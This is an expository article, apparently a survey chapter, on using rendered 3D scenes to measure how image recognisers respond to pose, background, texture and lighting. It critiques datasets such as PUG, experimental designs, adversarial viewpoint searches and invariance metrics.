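PUG: ImageNet has 724 assets in 151 ImageNet classes. It varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their defaults. There are 64 backgrounds, 18 object rotations, 18 camera rotations, 6 sizes, 9 textures and 7 lights, which makes 122 images per asset and 88,328 in total. Rendering every combination for one asset, with yaw, pitch and roll as separate factors, would produce over a billion images and take about 36 years on one processor.

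The saving comes at the cost of interactions. Suppose a recogniser names an upright mug on a plain background 90% of the time. Tipping the mug lowers this to 80%, and so does moving the upright mug to a cluttered kitchen. If the effects simply add, accuracy on a tipped mug in the kitchen should be 70%. Suppose it is actually 30%. The interaction is then

(30 − 80) − (80 − 90) = −40 percentage points.

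A dataset that varies one factor at a time contains the first three conditions but not the fourth, so it would reveal the two mild weaknesses but not the serious one. PUG: ImageNet varies rotation, size and texture against a salt flat background, so its results for these factors may not hold for other backgrounds.

The dataset varies light only in an opera house. All 11 recognisers in the main results of *PUG* had their lowest accuracy on this factor. The paper describes the seven settings as light intensities, but the listed values are white and six saturated colours. The low scores could come from the coloured light, the opera house or both, and comparing them with the scores for size or pose does not show which.

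With PUG: Animals, a researcher can check whether a recogniser that names an elephant on a road also names the same elephant in a museum. Because the dataset contains every combination of its factors, researchers can also hold some combinations out for testing. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14, but did much worse when trained on only 30. The dataset covers few values of each factor, though. The camera moves only in yaw, so researchers cannot use the dataset to test how a recogniser handles an upside-down elephant.

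Galella and colleagues use a layout between the two. They render 5,000 scenes per mesh, varying all nine factors together, then fit a regression that includes products of pairs of factors. This can detect interactions with a fixed number of scenes, if the interactions are fairly smooth. A failure confined to one background and one zoom, like that of the orange in front of the mountain, would barely affect the fit.

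### Thousands of images of one object

These datasets can be less informative about a class than their size suggests, because many of the images show the same object. PUG: Animals has 3,072 images of elephants, all showing the same 3D elephant. 3DB's background study used the same mug in all 408 environments. Galella and colleagues rendered 5,000 scenes per mesh but had a median of four meshes per class, so a typical class has 20,000 images of four objects.

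The number of assets is the real sample size for a claim about mugs in general. With m assets and n images of each, the standard error of the accuracy for the class is roughly

√(σ_a²/m + σ_i²/(mn)),

where σ_a is the spread in accuracy between assets and σ_i the spread between images of one asset. If σ_a is 20 percentage points and σ_i is 50, then four mugs with 5,000 images each give an error of 10 points. More images hardly help, because they shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Forty mugs with 100 images each give an error of about 3 points with a fifth of the images. One mug is enough to show that liquid can change a label, but not to show how often it would do so across mugs.

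How researchers choose their assets also affects the result. If an experimenter keeps only assets that the recogniser gets right in the default scene, accuracy there is automatically 100%, and almost any change will appear to reduce it. This applies to 3DB's retextured objects, where the comparison starts from images the network had classified correctly. But if the experimenter keeps every asset, a failure may be due to a bad mesh. *PUG* acknowledges that the quality of the assets in PUG: ImageNet varies significantly.

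Galella and colleagues used a looser filter. They searched for any scene in which AlexNet, ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gave the right label. Each network succeeded on at least 98.6% of the meshes, so the filter removed very little. It was easy to pass because they looked specifically for scenes that raised the score of the right class, and a single odd view was enough. The three networks were also among the 20 that the study compared. It would be cleaner to have people judge the meshes or to use networks outside the comparison.

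### Objects that float

An environment map has no floor, so when Leclerc and colleagues placed a mug in front of one at a random position and angle, it floated, with no surface to receive its shadow. In MAPS, objects appear against a plain colour, and the pipeline does not yet support ground geometry or occlusion control.

If every image lacks a contact shadow, the recogniser has the same handicap in all of them. The problem is worse when the object's contact with the surface changes with the factor under study. Suppose a mug 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide stands on a rendered table, with its centre 5 cm above the surface. Rolling it by 90° about its centre leaves it hovering 1 cm above the table, while rolling it by 45° sinks its lower edge about 1.4 cm into the table. To keep the mug on the table, the experimenter has to change its position along with its rotation, or use a physics simulation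 to drop the mug and let it settle.

Another problem with full 3D backgrounds is that part of the scene can hide the object. The PUG researchers did not filter out such images, so some errors may be due to the hidden object rather than the recogniser. The *Spatial-Zero* pipeline avoids some of these errors by checking object placement before rendering.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

A newer kind of generator starts from photographs of a real place. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as many soft, coloured 3D blobs and adjusts their position, shape, opacity and colour until the rendered views match the photographs. A rasteriser can then draw the scene from new viewpoints in real time. *Real2Sim* (2026) presents a version for driving scenes that users can edit and combine with simulated physics.

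Robotics researchers use reconstructed scenes to test policies, which are programs that turn camera images into movements. For *PolaRiS* (2025), researchers scanned real settings into splats and added objects and a robot. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares success rates in its simulated scenes with those of real robots. On a task of stacking dishes, two policies that always succeeded in reality succeeded 34% and 64% of the time in simulation, and the third policy succeeded 40% of the time in reality but never in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated rates was 0.88, but it is based on only three policies. Some of the gap may not come from vision. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) attributes its mismatches to differences in both appearance and physics, and to the small number of trials.

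Splats provide realistic surroundings for testing recognisers but give less control. The colours of the blobs include the light and shadows present when the photographs were taken, so the experimenter cannot simply move a lamp. Image quality also drops at viewpoints far from the photographs used for training. In *Mind the Gap*, Jia and Appia (2026) trained splatting models on 16 scenes, leaving out either every eighth photograph or the same number from a single sector of the scene. Image quality was 3 to 12 decibels lower in the missing sector, which corresponds to between 2 and 16 times the squared pixel error. The gap remained on 31 photographs that both versions had left out, so it was not just that the missing views were harder to draw.

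Moving the camera around a reconstructed mug may therefore change the viewpoint and degrade the image at the same time, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. Jia and Appia found that image quality falls steadily as the angle to the nearest training photograph grows, so an experimenter can calculate this angle for every test view and take more photographs where it is large.

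## Choosing the images and measuring the response

A generator that varies five factors, with ten values each, can render a mug in 100,000 different scenes, and most generators have more factors. The experimenter therefore has to choose which scenes to render and what to record about the recogniser's response. Either choice can produce a misleading result, even if the images are perfect.

### Sweeps, grids and random samples

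With k factors of L values each, a one-factor sweep like PUG: ImageNet needs 1 + k(L − 1) images, or 46 for the mug, while a full grid like PUG: Animals needs L^k. But the sweep misses interactions between factors, and its results may hold only near the default scene.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) reduced this dependence by sweeping from many starting points. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 30 rendered vehicles and street objects. For each object, they picked 100 poses that the network had classified correctly, so changing the pose could only lower accuracy. From each pose, they gave each of the six position and rotation settings 100 random values in turn while keeping the other five fixed, which produced 60,000 images per object.

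Random sampling varies all the factors at once. If the recogniser's true accuracy is p, the standard error from n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n), however many factors there are. With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. But random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a recogniser fails in one scene out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of including no failures.

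The experimenter also has to choose the distribution from which to draw random rotations. Alcorn and colleagues drew each rotation angle uniformly, so an upside-down school bus was as likely as an upright one. Uniform angles don't give uniform orientations, though. With the rotation matrices given earlier, they produce too many views straight into the mouth of the mug or straight at its base. A model's accuracy on such a sample is a poor predictor of its accuracy on mugs in kitchens.

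### Eight images for five factors

Statisticians developed fractional factorial designs for experiments in which every trial is expensive. These designs test only some of the combinations in the full grid of factor settings, chosen so that each setting of one factor appears equally often with each setting of any other.

Suppose images of the mug vary in five factors, each with two values coded −1 and +1. They are pose A (upright or on its side), texture B (white or zebra), background C (plain or kitchen), light D (bright or dim) and distance E (near or far). The full grid has 32 images, but a 2^(5−2) design needs only eight. It includes every combination of A, B and C, and sets the other two factors as the products D = AB and E = AC.

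| Image | A: pose | B: texture | C: background | D = AB: light | E = AC: distance | Score for "mug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 90% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 90% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 90% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 10% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 90% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 90% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 90% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 10% |

The effect of a factor is the mean score at +1 minus the mean score at −1. The table shows scores for an imaginary recogniser that fails only on zebra mugs in dim light, whatever their pose. Yet the four mugs on their sides average 50% and the four upright mugs average 90%, so turning a mug on its side appears to lower the score by 40 points. This false effect arises because the design never shows an upright zebra mug in dim light.

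The algebra gives the same answer. Squaring any column gives a column of +1s, so BD = B(AB) = A and CE = C(AC) = A. The column for pose is therefore identical to the columns for the interaction of texture and light and the interaction of background and distance. The calculation gives the sum of these three effects and the five-way interaction, and no analysis of the eight scores can separate them.

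If I stands for a column of +1s, the two definitions imply I = ABD = ACE = BCDE. Multiplying these terms by B shows that the effect of texture can't be separated from the AD interaction. In the same way, C can't be separated from AE, D from AB, or E from AC. A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest term equal to I, which here is three. In a Resolution III design, the effects of single factors can be separated from each other but not from two-factor interactions.

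A Resolution IV design would also separate the main effects from two-factor interactions. Eight images are too few to do this for five factors, because the fourth factor can use the column ABC, but the fifth then has to use AB, AC or BC, and each of these creates a three-letter term. Adding eight more images with every sign reversed cancels ABD and ACE and leaves BCDE, so 16 images are enough. Setting E = ABCD in a fresh set of 16 is better, because it also separates the two-factor interactions from each other.

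With five factors and a renderer that takes a second per image, there is little reason not to render all 32 combinations. The saving matters when there are many factors. With 16, the full grid has 65,536 images, while a Resolution IV design needs only 32. Testing two values per factor can still miss a failure at a value between them. For example, a recogniser may identify a mug from the front and the back but not from the side.

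### An audit with F-ratios

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, recommends fractional factorial designs for auditing recognisers and gives the eight-image design above as an example. Sarkar calls it Resolution IV and claims that it leaves the main effects unconfounded. It is Resolution III, so an experimenter who relied on it could blame pose for a problem with dimly lit zebra mugs. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's two main audits, which used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images, so those audits provide no evidence that eight images are enough.

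The audit takes one factor at a time, groups the images by its value, and compares the recogniser's loss (a measure of error) between and within the groups:

F = [Σ_l n_l (m_l − m)² / (L − 1)] / [Σ_l Σ_i (y_li − m_l)² / (N − L)].

Here y_li is the loss on image i in group l, m_l is the mean of that group's n_l losses, m is the overall mean, L is the number of groups and N is the number of images. F is around 1 if the factor has no effect. In the table above, pose, texture and light each have an F of 3, and background and distance each have an F of 0. F measures the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the effect, so repeating the design with ten mugs that all behave the same way would raise the 3 to 39, even though the effects would be no larger.

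Sarkar first tested the audit on dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in scale, orientation and position. A small convolutional network was trained to classify the shapes. Sarkar introduced two biases into its 30,000 training images. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only five of the 40 orientations appeared.

The audit clearly exposed the missing orientations (F = 45.9), but the evidence on position is much weaker. Horizontal position had an F of 2.1, compared with 5.8 for scale and 1.5 for vertical position, although Sarkar had planted no bias in scale or vertical position. All of these effects were statistically significant. With 5,000 images and 32 positions in each direction, horizontal position explains about 1.3% of the variance in the loss and vertical position about 0.9%. Sarkar's classification rule would also count scale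 and vertical position as problems, but the results table leaves them unclassified. Someone who did not know where the bias was would probably have investigated scale before horizontal position.

A one-factor analysis is badly suited to detecting this kind of shortcut. A network that relied entirely on position would call everything on the left a square. In balanced test images, it would be right a third of the time whether the shape was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Its average loss would therefore be the same at every position, and the shortcut would appear only in the interaction between position and shape. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need a larger analysis.

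Sarkar then trained the network further on 3,000 images aimed at the two biases, which raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Adding a penalty for feature changes between images that differed only in horizontal position lowered the final accuracy to 75.1%. But the same number of untargeted images from balanced data gave 82.4%, and domain randomisation, which varies the factors broadly at random, gave 85.1%. Sarkar treats these as "oracle" references because they come from the full balanced distribution. However, anyone with a controllable generator can draw balanced images, and in this experiment that was simpler and more effective than targeting. Targeting might still help when images are hard to produce, but the experiment does not test this.

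In a second experiment, the network labeled every pixel in scenes of three objects. Its 500 training scenes varied only in the objects' material. Background complexity had by far the largest F in the audit, at 89.8. Targeted training raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.948 to 0.998 with the penalty and to 0.9995 without it. With untargeted images, the overlap was 1.000.

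After training with the penalty, F rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that the network had turned to other cues. The rise could also be an artefact of the ratio. When the overlap is 0.998, very little error remains, so the denominator of F is probably tiny and even a trivial effect of camera angle can produce a very large F. Reporting the errors at each camera angle would show which explanation is right.

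The third experiment tested whether the audit can detect entanglement, in which a generator changes a second factor when asked to change only one. Sarkar compared a clean generator of coloured shapes with a faulty one whose "rough" style enlarged the shape by 30% and whose "sketchy" style shrank it by 21%. With the faulty generator, F rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. These changes fit the planted fault, but F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6. Experimenters rarely have a clean version of the same generator, and without one, an F of 7.1 for style would suggest that the recogniser is sensitive to style. Measuring the size of the shapes in the images would be a more direct check.

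### Searching for failures

A search uses each result to decide what to render next, and concentrates on scenes that the recogniser gets wrong. Alcorn and colleagues searched for a pose w, consisting of three position coordinates and three angles, that makes the network as confident as possible in a chosen wrong label t:

w* = argmax_w f_t(G(w)).

Their simplest method was to draw random poses and keep the best. Their second method estimated the slope of the loss 𝓛 for label t by rendering two slightly different poses for each coordinate,

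∂𝓛/∂w_i ≈ [𝓛(w_i + h/2) − 𝓛(w_i − h/2)] / h,

with h = 0.001, and then took a small step downhill. They represented each angle by its cosine and sine, so that 0° and 360° count as the same pose. This gives nine coordinates and 18 renderings per step. A third method took its gradients from a differentiable renderer.

All three methods started from the best pose in a preliminary random search and ran for 100 steps. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often for each object. Random search reached the target label in 78% of trials, finite differences in 92%, and the differentiable renderer in 32%. Alcorn and colleagues found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy, and they caution that its figure is not directly comparable with the others. Comparing random search with finite differences isn't quite fair either, because random search tries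 one pose per step, so finite differences used about 18 times as many images.

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, made the search part of the evaluation itself. For an object o with label y and viewing conditions s, an ordinary test estimates the average loss E_{o,s}[L(f(G(o, s)), y)]. Their examiner instead estimates

E_o[max_s L(f(G(o, s)), y)],

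which is the average over objects of each object's worst case. They tried two kinds of search over nine settings for light and camera. One was a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose the settings one after another and received a reward for high loss. The other was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth statistical model to all the losses so far and picks the next scene where the model allows the highest loss.

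The recognisers were AlexNet and ResNet-34, both trained on renderings of 55 classes of object, so the gap between rendered and real images did not affect the results. With the reinforcement-learning examiner, AlexNet's average probability for the right class was 64% at the start, 66% after 100 steps, 19% after 300 and 2% after 500. With Bayesian optimisation, it fell from 60% to 44% after 100 steps and was still 25% after 500. The probability could rise between steps because each figure is for the latest scene the examiner chose, not the worst it had found. The results also show that a "worst case" depends on how long and how well the examiner has searched.

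Shu and colleagues also planted a weakness by training a ResNet-34 only on camera elevations between −30° and 30°. They then let the examiner vary all nine settings. For a rendered can, the errors included two large clusters, one of views from above and one of views from below. This recovers the planted weakness more cleanly than Sarkar's audit did for position, although they show it for only one object.

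Some of the worst cases may be due to ambiguous images rather than flaws in the recogniser. Shu and colleagues found barrels and bowls especially vulnerable because both look like generic round shapes from below. Their definition requires that a person could still label every image, but a search for high loss will tend to select ambiguous views if the allowed range contains any.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, were concerned that a single worst viewpoint might exploit an error in the rendering, or be too precise for a real camera to reproduce. They therefore searched for a distribution p(v) of viewpoints v, by maximising

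E_p(v)[L(f(G(v)), y)] + λH(p(v)).

H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. The images came from neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that learn the colour and density at each point of a scene from pictures taken at known camera positions. Computing gradients through the NeRF would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400 × 400 pixel image, so Dong and colleagues instead estimated the gradient from the losses on 50 sampled viewpoints per step.

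They tested the method on 100 3D models. With λ = 0, ResNet-50 misclassified 96% of the objects viewed from the centre of the distribution when the NeRF made the image, and 87% when the image came from the original 3D model. With λ = 0.01, the viewpoints were much more varied, with a standard deviation in yaw of 21.6° rather than 4.6°, and the error rates were 98% and 91%. So spreading the search out made the results somewhat less dependent on the NeRF's errors.

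However, each of these distributions has a single centre. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for not finding diverse adversarial viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can cover separate regions where the model fails.

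### A worst case is not a failure rate

In the ViewFool experiments, ResNet-50 was wrong on about 19% of the images used to train the NeRFs, 54% of images of the same objects from random viewpoints, and 98% of the objects at the viewpoint the search found. The first two figures are failure rates for different distributions of viewpoints. The third is the share of objects for which the search found a failure, and it does not measure how often a camera would end up at such a viewpoint.

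Even a very good recogniser can have a bad worst case. If it fails on 1% of images of every object, and the failures are independent, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random images of an object is 1 − 0.99^n. For n = 300, this is 95%, so an experimenter could report that the recogniser "fails on 95% of objects" although it is right on 99% of images. A more efficient search would raise the figure without any change in the recogniser.

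A failure rate can be just as misleading if rare failures are very harmful. Shu and colleagues imagine a driving test with a million ordinary images and one image of a baby in front of the car. A program that never stops would get a nearly perfect score. When rare failures matter this much, one failure found by search is more useful than the average score, provided the scene could really occur.

Worst-case images also make a skewed benchmark. Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the viewpoints that their search had found for ResNet-50, and tested 40 classifiers on them. Most were 70–80% accurate from natural viewpoints, but none exceeded 50% on the new images. Many of the failures therefore carry over to other networks. But because the search targeted ResNet-50, the benchmark does not fairly compare ResNet-50 with the other classifiers.

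### Accuracy and changed labels

The most common measure is accuracy at each value of a factor. It can reveal differences between recognisers that score about the same on photographs. In *PUG*, a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection scored 84.3% on ImageNet photographs, and a Swin transformer scored 83.6%. On PUG: ImageNet, the vision transformer scored 28.5% when the texture varied and 37.5% when the camera turned around the vertical axis, while the Swin transformer scored 40.1% and 56.0%.

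The Swin transformer also did better on every other factor, so it may be more accurate on these particular 3D assets rather than less sensitive to changes in texture or viewpoint. Each network's drop in accuracy from the default scene would measure sensitivity better than its average accuracy over all values of a factor.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a recogniser correctly names 80 of 100 upright mugs and 80 of the same mugs on their sides. It may have failed on the same 20 mugs both times, or on 20 different ones, in which case tipping changed whether the answer was right for 40 mugs. The label-change rate compares the two images of each mug directly:

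(1/N) Σ_i 1[label of x_i ≠ label of x_i′],

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. This needs no correct labels, and it also registers a change from one wrong answer to another. It ignores confidence, so a fall in the probability of "mug" from 95% to 40% doesn't count if every other label is still less likely.

### What a constant label can hide

A recogniser might describe each image by three numbers and label it "mug" if the first is larger than the second, and "vase" otherwise. If an upright mug gives (4, 1, 0), a mug on its side gives (4, 1, 5), and an upright vase gives (1, 4, 0), both mugs are labelled "mug" because their first two numbers are the same. But tipping the upright mug onto its side moves the feature vector 5 units, while replacing it with the vase moves it only about 4.2. Another program that uses the same features, for example to search for similar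 pictures, might be badly affected.

A distance between feature vectors would detect this change. But a small distance, like a constant label, can also come from a recogniser that barely responds to differences between images, such as the earlier one that labelled every mug a vase. Any measure of invariance therefore needs a comparison with images that should produce a different response.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built this comparison into their score. They treated each unit of a network, which contributes one number to the feature vector, as a detector that "fires" when its value passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the unit fired on about 1% of random inputs. They then took the inputs that activated it most strongly, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The invariance score of unit i is

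S(i) = L(i)/G(i),

where L(i) is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G(i) the rate on random ones. A unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs and 1% of random inputs scores 30. A unit that always fires scores only 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the score with synthetic images of striped patterns and with natural video frames up to a twelfth of a second apart. Across 378 small networks, the scores for shifting the stripes agreed well with those for videos in which the scene shifted. The agreement was weaker for rotation, which they attributed partly to the small additional movements of a hand-held camera. Whether synthetic and natural images lead to similar conclusions can thus depend on the factor being tested.

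If the images form a full grid, the experimenter can also divide the variation in the features among the factors. The feature vector is written as

φ(z) = mean + Σ_k a_k(z_k) + remainder,

where a_k(z_k) is the average change associated with one value of factor k. Take a single feature that is 8 for an upright mug, 6 for a mug on its side, 4 for an upright vase and 2 for a vase on its side. The mean is 5, the object adds or subtracts 2, and the pose adds or subtracts 1. The object therefore accounts for 4/5 of the variance and the pose for 1/5, with no remainder. Aubry and Russell used a decomposition of this kind on their rendered chairs and other objects, to compare how strongly each layer of a network responded to factors such as style and viewpoint. It guards against blindness, because the variation due to pose appears next to the variation due to the object.

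### Equivariance as parallel change

The remainder is zero in this example because tipping lowers the feature by 2 for both the mug and the vase. With full feature vectors, such a change would move every object in the same direction by the same amount. *PUG* tests the direction. For animal i, let v_i be the feature vector with one background minus the feature vector with another. The similarity of the changes for animals i and j is the cosine of the angle between them,

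cos(v_i, v_j) = v_i · v_j / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖).

It is 1 if the changes are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over pairs of images and over changes of background, and did the same for texture and size.

Across nine image-text models, including several versions of CLIP, the average was 0.78 for background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. So a new background moves the features of different animals in similar directions, while a new size moves them in almost unrelated ones. The changes in the captions' vectors were much more regular, at 0.87, 0.81 and 0.71 in the same order, but all the captions followed one template. The change in an image's features had little in common with the change in its caption's vector, with averages of 0.22, 0.07 and 0.04.

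A representation can be equivariant in Lenc and Vedaldi's sense and still give a low cosine. They allow any simple map that is the same for all images, while parallel differences correspond only to adding a constant vector. For example, if enlarging the object rotated every feature vector by 90°, (1, 0) would become (0, 1) and (0, 1) would become (−1, 0). The differences, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a cosine of 0, although one linear map accounts for both. *PUG* mentions the related problem that these models place their feature vectors on a sphere, where straight-line differences are only a rough guide.

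The cosine also doesn't measure the length of the change. An average of 0.06 for size could mean that size changes the features a lot in unpredictable directions, or that it hardly changes them at all. The second would be desirable if the model needs to recognise animals at any distance. Reporting the average length of the differences alongside the cosine would distinguish the two.

### Invariance inferred from training

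Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, rendered one set of training images with a cue, such as realistic texture, and another without it. They trained a detector on each set, using features from AlexNet, and compared the detectors on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. If the detector trained without the cue performed no worse, they inferred that the features were invariant to that cue.

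For a version of AlexNet already trained further on Pascal photographs, plain grey objects on white backgrounds worked about as well as textured objects in realistic scenes. But grey objects on real backgrounds gave a mean average precision 6 to 9 points lower. Peng and colleagues suggest that the grey objects did not stand out enough. Removing texture therefore did harm only with some backgrounds, which a test that varied texture on white backgrounds alone would have missed.

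Without the further training on Pascal photographs, AlexNet's features worked best when the renderings had realistic textures and backgrounds, so invariance to a missing cue depended on what the network had already learned. Halving the number of 3D models reduced the mean average precision from 28.9% to 23.5%, which Peng and colleagues interpret as weaker invariance to shape. However, this test reduces the variety of shapes rather than removing shape as a cue.

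Testing on photographs ensures that the recogniser cannot fail merely because a test image looks rendered. But equal performance is only indirect evidence that the features are invariant to texture. The features may change a great deal when the texture is removed, and the new detector could learn to use the ones that stay the same. Comparing an object's feature vectors with and without texture would test invariance directly.

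## Pose and viewpoint: what rendered objects revealed

Researchers have used rendered objects to test how well recognition models handle views that photographers rarely take. Published accuracy losses range from about 5 to about 80 percentage points. Much of this spread comes from the choice of poses, so the figures mean little without a description of the views tested.

### Random poses of 30 objects

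Alcorn and colleagues first tested Inception-v3 on ordinary views of their vehicles and street objects. They rendered each object upright at three distances and 12 yaw angles, and the network classified 83.23% of the images correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The score for the renderings is somewhat inflated, because they had bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, judged partly by this test. Even so, the network could clearly recognize the rendered objects.

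They then gave the objects random positions and rotations on a plain grey background. The median accuracy over the 30 objects fell to 3.09%, the basis for the paper's headline claim that networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space. The wrong answers also varied widely, with the 30 objects together receiving 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

This pose space includes many views that would be hard for anyone. In the ordinary views, the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object. In the random poses, the object could be anywhere in a range 28 units deep, so at least 71% of the poses put it farther away than any ordinary view did. An object that just fits the frame at a distance of 4 fills only a seventh of the frame's width at 28. At the near end of the range, a bus may be so close that the picture shows little more than yellow paint. Only the object's centre had to be inside the frame,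 so parts of the object could be cut off.

Alcorn and colleagues compared the network's accuracy on these images with its own accuracy on ordinary views, not with people's accuracy, so the 97% error rate does not measure the gap between the network and a human observer. A person would surely score above 3% on these images but might fall well short of 100%. Some of the images the network got wrong are easy for people, such as an overturned school bus, but Alcorn and colleagues themselves call assigning a class to an arbitrary pose "ill-posed".

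Distance cannot explain all of the errors, though. The one-factor sweeps described earlier started from correctly classified poses and kept the distance fixed, yet a new pitch typically caused an error 83% of the time, a new roll 81% and a new yaw 69%. The network was also far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side. Rotation is therefore a real weakness, but a less extreme one than the headline suggests, because the network still recognised roughly 17% to 31% of the randomly rotated images at a workable distance.

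The paper also reports the smallest rotations that caused an error, starting from poses found by random sampling. These were typically about 8° in pitch, 9° in roll or 10° in yaw. Many of the starting poses were probably odd ones that the network only just got right. The figures don't mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it turns by 10°, and the 83.23% accuracy over 12 yaw angles suggests that it doesn't. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error, which suggests that some of the labels were unstable before any rotation.

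To see whether other networks make the same errors, Alcorn and colleagues tested them on images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, using 1,350 images per object. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, got 75.5% wrong on the 13 objects it could be tested on.

These figures should be compared with how often the other networks fail on unselected random poses. In another of the paper's experiments, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the 99.9% is little evidence that it shares Inception-v3's particular weaknesses. The wrong labels are more informative. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1% of its errors, which is a lot of agreement when there are 1,000 labels to choose from.

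### Rotation at a fixed size

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, removed distance as a variable by rendering 17 objects at a fixed size. They turned each object about one axis at a time and showed it against plain grey and two photographs of its usual surroundings. This produced 27,540 images, one every 2° for each object, axis and background. They chose objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright, and used these near-upright images as the baseline.

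All 38 networks in the study did worse on the other poses. Their accuracy dropped by 29.5 percentage points on average, with a range of 14.5 to 45.5. Better networks may partly explain why these drops were smaller than Inception-v3's 80 points, but even the worst of the 38 lost much less than that, so removing the very distant and very close views probably made a large difference.

Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Networks with more training data generally did better, but the SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of images, while SWAG's included only cropped and flipped ones. Size also mattered, since a smaller Noisy Student network, with 66 million parameters instead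 of 480 million, was only about as good as many networks trained on less data.

Accuracy was lowest when objects were turned about 90°. This makes sense for many objects, because a table turned 180° in pitch still has a table-like outline, while one turned 90° shows only its top or underside. Most networks handled rotations in the plane of the image slightly better than rotations out of it.

Abbas and Deny compared turning only the object with turning the whole image, and found that the background affected weaker and stronger networks differently. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better when it turned with the object. Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks get useful information from upright surroundings, whereas the mismatch between an upright street and an overturned vehicle hurts the best networks. Removing the natural backgrounds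 raised the accuracy of only the best networks, which fits this explanation. For these networks, part of the apparent effect of pose comes from the implausible scene.

They also combined factors, using grey backgrounds only. Rotating objects about all three axes instead of one cost a further 6 to 16.5 points. When the objects' size varied as well, the total drop from ordinary views was between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

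P(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized).

If a network recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones, the rule predicts 56% for objects with both changes. Moderate losses compound quickly, even without a severe hidden interaction like that of the tipped mug in the kitchen. This helps explain how a study that varies six settings at once can arrive at 3%.

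### Photographs from many sides

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on real images, using about 10,000 frames in ten categories from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. They compared the results with accuracy on photographs of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that mostly shows objects in their usual poses. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on CO3D on average, and four of the networks did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2.

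One explanation, suggested by Abbas and Deny, is that the workers did not film all the unusual views that a renderer can produce. Someone filming a bench, for example, walks around it, which mainly changes the yaw, and does not turn it over or film it from below. The 5.2-point gap on photographs and the 29.5-point gap on renderings therefore cover different poses, so the smaller gap neither confirms nor refutes the larger one.

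The 5.2 points don't isolate the effect of viewpoint either, because the frames and the ImageNetV2 photographs show different objects in different places. The objects in the videos may be easier or harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the angle. A direct check would compare photographs of the same bench upright and overturned.

### Yaw, pitch and roll in PUG: ImageNet

If walking around an object is an easy change of viewpoint, then yaw should reduce accuracy less than pitch or roll in renderings too. The PUG: ImageNet results compare these rotations on the same assets. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for five of the networks in *PUG*. The CLIP model is the version trained on 400 million captioned images.

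| Network | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object pitch | Object roll | Camera yaw | Camera pitch | Camera roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 26.9 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 52.2 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 52.3 | 39.8 | 35.7 |

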